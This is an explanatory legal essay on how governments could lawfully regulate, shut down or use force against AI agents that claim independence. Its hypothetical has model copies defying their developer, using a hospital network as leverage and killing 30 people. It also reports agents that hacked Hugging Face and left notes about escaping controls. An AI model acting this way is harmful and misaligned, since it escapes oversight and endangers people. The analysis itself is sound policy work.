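# When a government may lawfully negotiate with, or declare war on, artificial agents that claim independence

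## What the question means and the legal terms it needs

An artificial agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as sending messages, moving money or running programs, not only by answering questions. Companies and private users already run many such agents. An artificial population is a large group of agents, often copies of one model, that act together. If an artificial population announced that it no longer answered to any human owner, a government would have to decide whether to switch it off, talk to it or use force against it, and would need legal authority for whichever option it chose.

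Legislators and treaty drafters wrote almost none of the relevant law with artificial agents that claim independence in mind, so lawyers have to reason by analogy from companies, rebel movements, unrecognized states and software that nobody owns. Some points are still firm because they depend on what a government may do on its own territory or to another state, whatever the target is. Others rest on a single scholar's argument or on inference that no court has tested.

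### Three meanings of a claim of independence

Someone who reports that artificial agents have claimed independence could mean any of these:

1. *A text.* The agents have issued a statement that they no longer take instructions from any human or company.
2. *No principal.* A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agent acts and who answers for it in law. Agents without one act for nobody, and nobody answers for what they do.
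3. *Control that others cannot easily take back.* The agents hold money, run machines or direct people, and neither their developer nor a court can quickly undo it.

Strictly speaking, the claim is only the text. Claiming independence, having no principal (someone who directs the agent) and being hard to take back can each occur without the others. A trading program whose owner has died may run for months without anyone directing it and never announce anything. A botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers, can be very hard to take back, yet the criminal who runs it is its principal. The text is also very easy to produce. Language Log's *Claude's Declaration of Independence* reproduces a parody of the American original in the voice of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which nobody would call a secession. Its self-evident truths include that "all questions are created worthy of a thoughtful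 answer".

A government's lawful options seem to depend far more on whether the agents have a principal and whether anyone can still control them than on the wording of their claim to independence. If there is a principal, the government has somebody to order, sue or arrest. If the developer or a hosting company can still cut the agents off, the question of war does not arise.

### Moltbook and the text on its own

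The best-documented example of such a text comes from Moltbook, an internet forum for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026 and Meta bought in March. Agents post there, and the rules allow humans only to watch. *Best Of Moltbook*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that within days an agent had opened a section named "The Claw Republic", described as the "first government & society of molts" ("molts" are the forum's agents). *Moltbook and the day the AI agents started a club*, an article in the Indian business newspaper Mint, describes threads in which agents drafted manifestos for the republic as a sovereign digital state and discussed how to handle "difficult" owners. Neither account mentions the republic having any money or machines, or any member refusing an order.

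It is unclear whether agents wrote what appeared on the forum. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reported that only about 17,000 humans owned the more than 1.6 million registered agents. Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts, which made up most of the total if the site still counted them. Nagli also found that he could pose as any agent and rewrite any post. Business Today (2026) relayed *MIT Technology Review*'s finding that a human pretending to be a bot had written one widely shared post, which called for private spaces where humans could not observe the agents.

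Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human from machine activity by timing. OpenClaw, the software behind most of the agents, wakes each one on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post, so erratic gaps between posts suggest that a person stepped in. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's gaps by their mean, and classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% were human-influenced. Li also looked for the origin of six themes that had made headlines, and found none that began with a clearly autonomous account. Manifestos against humanity, the theme closest to a claim of independence, fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after the site went offline for 44 hours and owners had to log their agents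 in again. Li takes the drop as a sign that people had been sustaining the theme.

These figures are less reliable than their precision suggests. Li had no sample of accounts with known operators to test the method on, and 82% of the accounts posted too rarely to classify. Li had to use the shutdown as the check instead, but the paper contradicts itself about which accounts returned first, naming the human-influenced accounts in one passage and the scheduled agents in another.

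There is also decent evidence of real automation. The Astral Codex Ten post argued that comments arrived too fast for people to have typed them all, and reported that the blogger's own agent wrote much like the others once he asked it to take part. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) found one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes. So *MIT Technology Review*'s verdict of "more puppetry than autonomy", quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), probably understates how much the software did without anyone typing.

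But an automated agent can still have a principal. On Moltbook, a human user creates each agent and sets its instructions, source material and goals (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, 2026). *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens such an agent to a "programmable persona", but notes that some owners leave their agents a good deal of latitude. A line quoted in *Autoreflection* (2026) reads, "My human gives me AUTONOMY." An owner who gives autonomy in this way can presumably withdraw it. From outside, though, nobody can tell how far a human controls a given account. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) draws on 61 days of the forum's data but could not determine whether a given agent was autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

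Even if agents wrote such a text unprompted, it would be unclear for whom they spoke. Cha and Kim had a language model search 1,706 posts for statements in which an author identifies with AI agents as a class and does at least two of the following: describes a shared situation, distinguishes agents from others such as humans or AI companies, or says what agents are owed or threatened by. Only 26 of 227 authors made any such statement, and five accounts produced 62% of them. A second model confirmed only 19 of 50 positive cases, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, a government that treated these statements as the view of a whole population would be relying mostly on a few accounts.

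As of early October 2026, no government is known to have answered the Claw Republic or any other claim of independence by artificial agents, though a private letter or a minor official's remark could have escaped notice. Agents have done more than write. Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that in the summer of 2026 the AI firm Hugging Face detected an attack on its systems, carried out without human guidance, in which the attacker stole data.

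### Persons, property and states

A partner at the law firm Trilegal, writing about Moltbook in Mint, argued that agents can now act like human beings "even though they are neither persons nor authorized by anyone". Agents are not persons under current law, but saying that nobody authorized them goes too far for Moltbook, where somebody installed every agent and gave it access to the site. An agent's disobedience does not settle whether the person who installed it is legally responsible for conduct that he or she never foresaw.

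A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights or duties in its own name. Humans qualify, and so do companies, which have no mind or body but become persons under a statute when someone files the required papers. Property is what legal persons own. As the law stands, an artificial agent consists entirely of property, namely software, servers and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It may operate a bank account, but it cannot own the money in it, and a court will look for the person behind the account. Some US states have settled the point with exclusion laws, which declare that AI systems are not, or cannot become, legal persons. In law, an "agent" is ordinarily a person who acts for another, so an artificial agent is an agent only in the engineers' sense.

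States are the main legal persons of international law. They can make treaties with one another, and the UN Charter protects each of them against force by the others. A non-state group is any other organized body, such as a rebel army or a criminal gang, and it does not have that protection in its own right. Recognition is a government's formal acceptance that an entity is a state, a government or a belligerent, and a government can grant one kind without the others. In 1861 Britain recognized the American Confederacy as a belligerent, meaning a party to a war with the rights that status carries, but never as a state.

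### War, armed conflict and two bodies of law

A declaration of war is a formal act that a state makes through the body its constitution names. Such declarations have become rare. The United States last declared war in 1942 and has since fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without declaring war.

An armed conflict is fighting to which the laws of war apply, whether or not anyone has declared war. Between states, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 cover both declared wars and any other armed conflict, even if one side denies that a war exists. If at least one side is not a state, the conflict is a non-international armed conflict, and each non-state side must be an organized armed group, meaning a force organized enough to count as a party to the conflict. This implies that a vote to declare war on a group of agents that had attacked nobody would not create an armed conflict under the Conventions,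 because their rule on declared wars concerns wars between states. This is an inference, since no legislature has held such a vote. The vote might still matter a great deal domestically, because a declaration of war can give a government emergency powers.

Two bodies of international law cover this subject. The law on the use of force determines when a state may resort to force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and the UN Security Council can also authorize force. The law of armed conflict governs how the parties fight once a conflict exists, and it binds both sides no matter who started it. A state lawfully defending itself still commits a war crime if it deliberately bombs a working hospital, and an aggressor's soldiers may follow every rule of combat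 even though their government had no right to begin the war.

Much of what a government might do to artificial agents falls under neither body of law. For example, police who enter a data centre in their own country and cut the power need a warrant or a statute, but they don't need to invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

### The test case

In a hypothetical case, twenty thousand copies of one model run on rented servers in two countries, A and B. The copies together hold $50 million in cryptocurrency and other digital assets. They announce that they no longer obey their developer, and they offer to keep a hospital scheduling network running if nobody shuts them down. The case has three versions, which differ in what happens next.

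- **Version 1:** The copies do no harm to anyone.
- **Version 2:** The copies cut the power to a region of A, working from servers inside A, and 30 people die.
- **Version 3:** The same attack on A comes from servers in B, and B will not act against them.

The case assumes that no human wrote the announcement and no human is directing the copies, so it avoids the doubt about human involvement that exists with Moltbook. It leaves open whether the developer, or whoever signed the server contracts, is still legally responsible for the copies. It also leaves open whether all 20,000 copies endorse the announcement or only the few that sent it.

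Their control is uneven. The hosting companies own the servers and can switch them off if they can tell which ones the copies are using. The money is harder to seize because cryptocurrency moves only with a secret key. If the copies alone hold the key, a court can order the transfer but has no person to compel. The hospital network gives both sides something to bargain over. Whether the copies' proposal is an offer or a threat depends on how quickly the hospitals could replace them.

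In version 1, a government faces a claim of independence and a practical problem, but it has suffered no injury. In version 2, 30 people have died, and the machines are still within reach of A's courts and police. In version 3, the machines are out of reach, and A could stop the attack only by sending soldiers, missiles or destructive code into the territory of a state that has not itself attacked anyone.

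## Whether the law can treat an artificial agent as a person

The copies in the test case would need to be a legal person to legally keep their $50 million or sue a hosting company that cut them off. Under current law they are not, but legislators could change that without first deciding whether agents are conscious.

### Personhood as a bundle of powers

Many legal theorists describe personhood as a bundle of separate powers, chiefly to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. A legislature can grant some of these and withhold the rest. A newborn, for example, can own a house but cannot sell it. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, points out that companies, foundations and states all hold such powers without being conscious.

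*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the rights and duties that make up legal personhood, so that each kind of AI system gets only those that solve some practical problem. Two of the paper's cases, as Brensing reports them, come close to a claim of independence: the "escaped AI", which acts beyond its owner's control, and the "orphan AI", whose principal has disappeared. A legislature taking this approach might let victims sue an orphaned agent, and set aside its money to pay them, without letting the agent sue anyone.

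Courts can already do part of this without making anything a person. In an action *in rem* (against a thing), such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828), a court decides who is entitled to property even if nobody knows who owns it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) stresses that the casks gained no rights. A government could presumably bring the same kind of action against the $50 million, though the judgment would not give it the secret key.

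### Status that the state creates and status that it recognizes

Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. Fictional persons, such as companies, exist because the law creates them, and the state can later dissolve them. Natural persons, such as human beings, exist whether or not an official has recorded them, and the law only recognizes them. If a government refuses to issue a birth certificate, it wrongs the child, who is still a person.

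If only the state can make an artificial agent a legal person, the agent does not become one by claiming independence. Similarly, twenty people who announce that they are a limited company don't have limited liability until somebody files the papers. Artificial agents could not file the papers themselves, because whoever files must already be a legal person, so a human or an existing company would have to do it for them.

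If personhood is a status that the state recognizes rather than confers, the agents' claim to be persons could in principle be true, and a government that ignored it could be making a factual mistake. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) gives the usual criteria as sentience and the capacity for self-governance, and judges that today's large language models do not meet them. The agents' claim would be poor evidence either way, because a language model trained on human writing can produce the sentence "I am a person" on request, and on Moltbook it was often unclear whether a human had made the request. The paper would consider only "suitably individuated" systems, and it is hard to say whether 20,000 copies of one model are 20,000 candidates for personhood or one.

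Natural personhood for machines is a scholarly argument that no court is known to have accepted. It draws on human rights law, whose drafters had humans in mind. Even among humans, who counts as a person has depended partly on politics. Jurisdictions disagree on whether personhood starts at conception, viability or birth, and American law once treated enslaved people as persons for some purposes and property for others. The former federal judge Katherine Forrest, in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), calls legal personhood a "flexible and political concept". Whether personhood is natural or political, some public body has to decide who qualifies, and the agent remains property until it does.

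The two kinds differ more in how they end. A state may dissolve a company at its discretion, but it would need a justification and a fair procedure to override a natural person's rights. Alexander and Simon think a reversible shutdown could meet those requirements. Alexander and colleagues also deny that an agent could progress from a company's kind of personhood to a human being's, because a company's rights rest on public policy and a human being's on what he or she is. On their account, agents that gained control of a company would be no closer to a right to exist.

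### What lawmakers and courts have decided

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding, and the Commission never proposed such a status. By October 2020 the Parliament's position was that AI systems have no legal personality.

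Courts and patent offices have not been receptive either. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system DABUS as the inventor. Brensing reports that Australia, the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU and Switzerland all rejected the applications on the ground that only a natural person can be an inventor. Alexander and colleagues surveyed the law in 2025 and found that it treated AI as an object wherever it addressed the question.

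Some American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for artificial intelligence under their own law. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, barring the grant of personhood to AI, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 by writing a similar exclusion into its code's general definition of "person". Utah's 2024 law forbids governmental entities to grant legal personhood to AI or to recognize it, so the ban also covers a status that the state acknowledges but did not create. Tennessee has since passed an exclusion law too.

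Much of this legislation was aimed at rivers as much as at software. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, by Tony Rost, who directs an organization called The Harder Problem, reports that after voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in 2024, a state representative introduced a bill against personhood for nonhuman entities. The bill lists 11 categories of these entities, including weather, atmospheric gases and AI. Bills in South Carolina and Missouri have the same list, and all three copy their definitions from Utah. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own AI bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

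Ohio's pending bill covers only AI and is far more detailed. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Claggett introduced in the 2025–26 session, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state". It would bar them from any form of legal personhood and from marrying, owning property, or serving as a director or manager of a company. AI systems also could not be held liable for anything.

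The bill is meant to ensure that a person always answers for what an AI system does. It attributes all assets associated with the system to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". If the copies in the test case were in Ohio, the $50 million would therefore formally belong to the developer or to whoever deployed them. Liability for harm is less clear. The bill makes harm the responsibility of "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", but in version 2 of the test case nobody directed the attack that killed 30 people. The developer counts as an owner, since the definition includes anyone who "creates" a system. But under a separate clause, developers may be liable if a defect in the system's design, construction or instructions causes the harm. A court would have to decide which clause governs a developer that has lost control of a system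 with no proven defect. It might instead rely on the owner's duty to maintain oversight, which makes inadequate supervision a possible ground for negligence.

### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has moved in the opposite direction. Its company-law bill, the work of deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger, would replace a 1972 statute and add two kinds of business that software could run.

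The first is the automated company. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* describes it as a company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the text sent to the Senate even allowed AI agents to make up the board of directors. The company would still be the legal person that holds the rights, duties and assets, and the program running it would have none of its own.

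*Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'* (Pollio, 2026) describes three further provisions. The company must identify itself as automated in its articles of incorporation. It is liable with its own assets for damage its algorithms or agents cause. Outsiders cannot inspect its code without a court order. The attorney Pablo Serdán criticized this last provision because a victim would have to go to court just to learn what went wrong.

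The second kind is the decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, which records its operations on a blockchain (the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies) and follows rules written into automated contracts. Its members share power over it. DAOs have a legal form in some places, including Wyoming since 2021 and the Marshall Islands since 2022. The Argentine version would allow a company with no human shareholders, but it would still need people in two roles, according to lawyers' analyses of the draft cited in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026). A legal representative must bind the organization whenever an act requires a person's signature, and a promoter must accept unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. It is less clear whether the promoter would still be liable for harm the organization did years later.

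The copies in the test case therefore could not found such an organization by themselves. They would need someone willing to sign for them and someone willing to risk a personal fortune, and either could turn out to be the principal the copies say they do not have.

The bill entered the Senate on 1 June 2026 and went to the committee on general legislation. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said her party would seek to require automated companies to have legally responsible humans. Río Negro's *La alerta global por la IA llegó al Congreso* reports that senators from several blocs had privately said they would not support autonomous companies, although more of them accepted the rest of the reform. As of early October the bill was still under discussion, and the version that let software run a company without a responsible human seems unlikely to pass.

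### Milei's argument and Harari's reply

President Javier Milei announced the plan in the *Financial Times* in early June, and the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari replied there a few days later. They were debating AI-run companies, but the debate is directly relevant to agents that claim independence, because Milei argues that legal status gives the state more control over them.

In his response to Yuval Harari, published in full in La Nación's *La respuesta de Milei a Yuval Harari por cuestionar su iniciativa*, Milei argues that legal personality gives an organization its own assets and assigns it the legal consequences of its activities. If AI-run companies are riskier than others, he argues, it is more important that victims have assets to claim against. He says an autonomous company would face the same penalties as one with human directors, and the state could dissolve it.

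Harari objects to legal personhood for AI because an AI-run company could own assets, hire people, sue and perhaps donate to political campaigns. He compares this status to a master key to the financial, economic and political systems, and says such companies would also become expert at finding legal loopholes. MDZ's *Un filósofo israelí cuestionó que Javier Milei le dé personalidad jurídica* reports his argument that prison, the penalty that most deters human executives, would not deter an AI, and that an AI chief executive would presumably do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which amounts to its death.

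Milei thinks this is inconsistent, because if bankruptcy is death to an AI, the AI has more to lose than a human executive and should be more careful to obey the law. But Harari's two claims are compatible. Fear of bankruptcy makes an agent careful when crime would bring bankruptcy closer, but tempts it to commit fraud when the company is already failing and fraud might save it. Human managers of failing firms face this temptation too, but they can go to prison for giving in to it.

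Milei's promise of equal penalties is also weaker than it sounds, because a company can pay no more than it owns. If a company has assets *A*, and a court would impose a penalty *F* with probability *p*, the expected penalty is *p* times the smaller of *F* and *A*. Suppose the copies ran a company with $50 million, caused $400 million of damage and had a 50% chance of being penalized for the full amount. Their expected penalty would be $25 million, against $200 million for a company able to pay in full. Serdán likewise points out that, under the bill, the victim bears whatever loss the company's assets don't cover.

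Human-run companies also have limited liability, but the law can disqualify or prosecute their managers. A 2017 law makes Argentine companies criminally liable for bribery and some related offences, so Serdán goes too far when he says they cannot be criminally liable. He is right, though, that a company without human officers leaves nobody to imprison. A legislature could narrow the gap by requiring minimum capital or insurance. Bullrich's amendment would put a human back in charge. Brensing has proposed something similar, in which AI systems act through operating companies under a human-controlled holding company.

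A more basic limit is that dissolving a company doesn't stop the software that controls it. Alexander and Simon treat the state's power to dissolve a company as an off-switch that already exists. But if A dissolved a company that the copies controlled, the copies would lose its bank account and contracts while still running on their servers and holding the key to their cryptocurrency. Alexander and colleagues give the reason for this limit when they argue that an AI system can never be identical with the fictional person set up around it.

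Milei has the stronger historical argument. El Litoral's *Milei y un intercambio directó sobre IA con un historiador* quotes Harari's warning that Milei hopes to make Buenos Aires a new Amsterdam but may make it a new Batavia, the Dutch East India Company's colonial capital. Milei replies that the Dutch state had given that company territory to administer, military force and the right to make treaties. The reported provisions of his bill include no such powers. But Harari's fear that companies beyond human control could come to dominate a country does not depend on the comparison. Milei's main reply to that fear is that competition keeps companies weak.

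Legal status would probably make it easier to fine agents that want bank accounts and access to courts, because they would have something to lose. It would help much less with a population that holds its own money and has no interest in registering. Others defend legal rights because they give agents a reason to keep the peace, as the legal scholar Peter Salib argues in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025).

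### The case against permanent exclusion

Supporters of exclusion laws have two main worries, liability and safety. They worry that companies will escape liability by blaming their software for harm. Oklahoma's sponsor said his bill would stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". On safety, Alexander and Simon name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with Harari, among those who fear that rights for AI would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system.

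Rost accepts that companies should not be able to pass liability to their software, and thinks no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. He objects that exclusion laws set no date or event that would make legislators reconsider them. In a survey he cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests that these laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies should trigger a review.

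Calling these laws "permanent" overstates their effect, since any later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. Rost's worry is better described as one about inertia, but his main example is not a very close parallel to the AI laws. After Congress barred a federal health agency in 1996 from using money to promote gun control, funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 percent, although the law had not banned the research. Rost concedes that the AI laws do not restrict research funding.

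Legislatures routinely decide who has legal powers, and denying AI systems personhood is a decision of that kind. The Ohio bill also declares that AI systems are not sentient, which is a factual claim that a vote cannot make true. The drafters could drop this declaration and lose little, because the clauses on assets and liability would work without it. If AI systems later proved to be sentient, a law with only those clauses would not contain a false statement, though it would still deny them any standing in court.

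The Nonhuman Rights Project, which has asked courts to recognize certain animals as legal persons, has challenged Utah's law on separation-of-powers grounds. The case was pending when Rost wrote. If the challenge succeeds, a Utah court could again consider whether something other than a human is a person, a question the legislature had tried to settle.

### How far one state's decision reaches

A US state can create a legal person that the rest of the country mostly accepts. Nearly all American companies are created this way. However, the Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) that a state may set conditions before admitting another state's corporation, though later rulings on interstate commerce narrowed that power considerably.

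The federal government decides who counts as a person under its own statutes. By default the word includes companies, so a state-registered company would usually qualify, no matter who or what ran it. An AI system probably would not qualify, even if a state had certified it as a person. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the American case in the DABUS litigation, a federal appeals court held that an inventor under the Patent Act must be a human being. No state law could have changed that result, because the court was interpreting an act of Congress. However, federal courts decide whether a corporation can sue by looking to the law under which it was organized, so a state could give agents indirect access to those courts through a company.

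A state's decision to grant or refuse legal personhood to an artificial agent does not bind the federal government. The Ohio bill covers only "the laws of this state". Congress could charter its own AI-run companies, as it chartered the national bank that the Supreme Court protected from Maryland's taxes in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), and federal law would probably override a state law that excluded them. No court has come close to ruling that an artificial agent is a person under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny any person due process, but if the Supreme Court ruled that way, every state would have to comply.

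Other countries are not bound to recognize a foreign legal person, but their courts often do, as a courtesy between legal systems. In *Bumper Development v. Commissioner of Police* (1991), the English Court of Appeal let an Indian temple sue for the return of a bronze idol. The temple was a legal person under Indian law, though it could not have been one under English law. An English judge might extend the same courtesy to an Argentine automated company, or refuse on public policy grounds. If Ohio passed HB 469, a court there would have to decide whether the bill's ban on AI directors applied to companies registered abroad.

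Suppose that B, the second country in the test case, registered a company for the copies to run. A's police could still seize the company's servers in A, since a foreign company's property is subject to the law of the place where it is. But many investment treaties protect any company organized under the other country's law, and if A and B had such a treaty, the company might be able to claim compensation from A before an international tribunal.

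## Who can withdraw an agent's autonomy, and by what procedure

An artificial agent can act only while it runs on somebody's servers and has access to other systems through somebody's accounts. Whoever controls those servers or accounts can usually stop the agent without asking a court. A government can always ask them to do so, but if they refuse or are unable to, it needs a legal power to compel them or to act itself, and each such power has conditions.

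### The developer and the server host

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can stop the model at any time, because it owns both. It needs no warrant, and current law gives the software no right to a hearing. A customer who has built an agent on the developer's model can also stop that agent, and the developer can usually suspend the customer's account under its terms of service.

Under agency law, a principal can revoke a human agent's authority at any time, even in breach of contract, but deals the agent makes afterward still bind the principal if the other side reasonably believed that the authority continued. A court might apply the same rule to artificial agents, so a developer that had lost control of the copies in the test case would be wise to warn the copies' banks and suppliers quickly.

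Outsiders who deal with an agent may not know whose it is. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to an identified legal person, and recommends that organizations admit only registered agents. An agent that had escaped its principal would presumably not register, but fewer companies would then be willing to deal with it.

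A developer has no power over copies of its model outside its own systems. If it has published the weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model. If copies have moved to another company's servers, the developer may not break in to retrieve them, since the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for recovering one's own software.

A developer also cannot always delete an agent it has switched off. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Destroying evidence to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, so after serious harm a developer would be safer suspending the agents and keeping their weights and logs.

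A hosting company's contracts typically allow it to suspend customers who break its rules. In the EU, the Digital Services Act generally requires the company to give the customer reasons. If it cuts off an innocent customer by mistake, it may owe damages. In the test case, a company that knew the hospitals relied on the copies' scheduling network, and disconnected it without warning, might also be liable for injuries to patients.

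### Court orders, warrants and forfeiture

A court needs a person it can give orders to or property it can seize. In the United States, a federal injunction binds the parties to a case, their staff, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It could not bind copies of an agent, because they are not legal persons, but it could bind their developer or hosting company. Courts can also order companies that have done nothing wrong to help. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled on two lines, but warned that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens.

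Investigators who want to remove software themselves can apply for a search warrant. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure normally limits a judge to property in the judge's own district. Since December 2016, a judge has been able to authorize remote searches elsewhere if someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location, or if the case concerns hacked computers in five or more districts. Investigators must show probable cause that they will find evidence of a crime or property used in one, and must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners.

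The FBI used warrants in this way in August 2023 against Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, over 200,000 of them in the United States. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which sent the infected computers a program to uninstall the malware. The Justice Department also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. The disruption was temporary, and Microsoft reported a new Qakbot campaign that December.

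The copies in the test case rent their servers, so if A were the United States, ordinary warrants for the data centres would be enough once investigators knew which ones to search. Showing that there was a crime could be harder, because American criminal statutes apply to persons and the test case assumes that no human directed the copies. In version 1 there is no apparent crime, so a judge should refuse a warrant. In version 2, 30 people are dead and investigators cannot yet rule out a human culprit or criminal negligence by the developer, which is probably enough for a warrant.

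Police can also enter a building without a warrant to prevent imminent death or serious injury, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006). They could therefore cut the power to the servers while the attack in version 2 was under way. No court is known to have considered what happens to a warrant if the investigation proves that no person committed an offence.

A forfeiture suit, like the action against the casks of wine, names the property as the defendant. The government must show that the property more likely than not came from a crime or helped someone commit one. It must also publish a notice, and anyone with a legal interest in the property can contest the claim. The copies could not contest it, because a claimant has to be a person. In version 2, if the government could connect the $50 million to an offence and neither the developer nor a customer came forward,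 it would probably win the money by default.

The government would still need the key to collect the money. *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin* concerned bitcoin that a hacker had stolen from Silk Road, an online drug market. The government got the coins in 2020 because the hacker, whom the court papers call Individual X, agreed to hand them over.

### Regulators

The EU has the most explicit power to withdraw a model. Under its AI Act, the European Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Where necessary, it can then tell the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or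 €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider has a right to be heard first and can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves among the possible systemic risks, so its drafters had considered something like an artificial population. But the Commission can give these orders only to a provider. If the developer in the test case recalled its model, new customers could not get it, but the 20,000 copies that had stopped obeying the developer would keep running.

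No US federal regulator is known to have an equivalent power over AI models. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. The law allows the attorney general to seek fines but does not let any agency order a shutdown.

Older American cases about dangerous property may be more useful. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy spoiled poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. The same reasoning might support an order to disconnect dangerous servers at once, if a statute or ordinance authorized it. The servers' owner, not the agent, would have the right to a later hearing.

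### Emergency powers

Two American emergency statutes could apply to computer networks. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President freeze property and forbid dealings in it after declaring a national emergency. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President, after issuing a proclamation, close communications facilities or have the government use them in return for compensation, under conditions that depend on which power is used.

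| Power | Foreign link | War or threat of war |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA: freeze property | Required: a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and a foreign interest in the property | Not required |
| IEEPA: confiscate property | Required: the owner must be foreign and involved in the hostilities or attack | Armed hostilities, or an attack by a foreign country or foreign nationals |
| Section 706: close or use radio stations | Not required | Not required: a national emergency or public disaster is enough |
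| Section 706: close or use wire facilities | Not required | Required |

Data centres mostly communicate by cable, so a President would probably need the power over wire communication, which Congress added in January 1942, weeks after Pearl Harbor. Software running inside the United States probably would not create a "threat of war" in the sense Congress had in mind. It is also unclear whether a data centre counts as a facility for wire communication, since its main business is computing.

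A President has little power to act against private property without a statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority during the Korean War. The same limit applies to the "Super Intelligence Force", whose head President Trump named in October 2026. No statute is known to give the force powers of its own. Unless Congress passes one, the force can advise and coordinate, but any order to switch off a company's servers would have to use a power that existing law gives the President or an agency.

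### Van Loon v. Treasury

Sanctions under IEEPA have already failed once against software that nobody controlled. Tornado Cash hides the origin of cryptocurrency. Users pay coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address, so observers cannot easily link the two payments. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change or remove at least 20 of these programs. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued.

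In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that Treasury had exceeded its authority by sanctioning Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers "property" in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The court read "property" in its ordinary sense, as something capable of being owned, and said that an owner can typically exclude other people. It concluded that the programs were not property because nobody could exclude anyone from using them. Treasury cited its own regulation, which counts contracts and services "of any nature" as property. The court answered that everything on the regulation's list can be owned, and that the programs were neither contracts nor services. It added that the programs kept running despite the sanctions, and that the North Korean hackers who used them could still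 withdraw their money. The court left any update of the statute to Congress.

The Fifth Circuit's Tornado Cash decision binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it may not apply to cases whose facts differ much. The law firm BCLP argues in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that the reasoning seems not to apply where an organization keeps some control over its software. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* makes a similar point about programs that developers can upgrade, a feature that some legislation on decentralized organizations requires.

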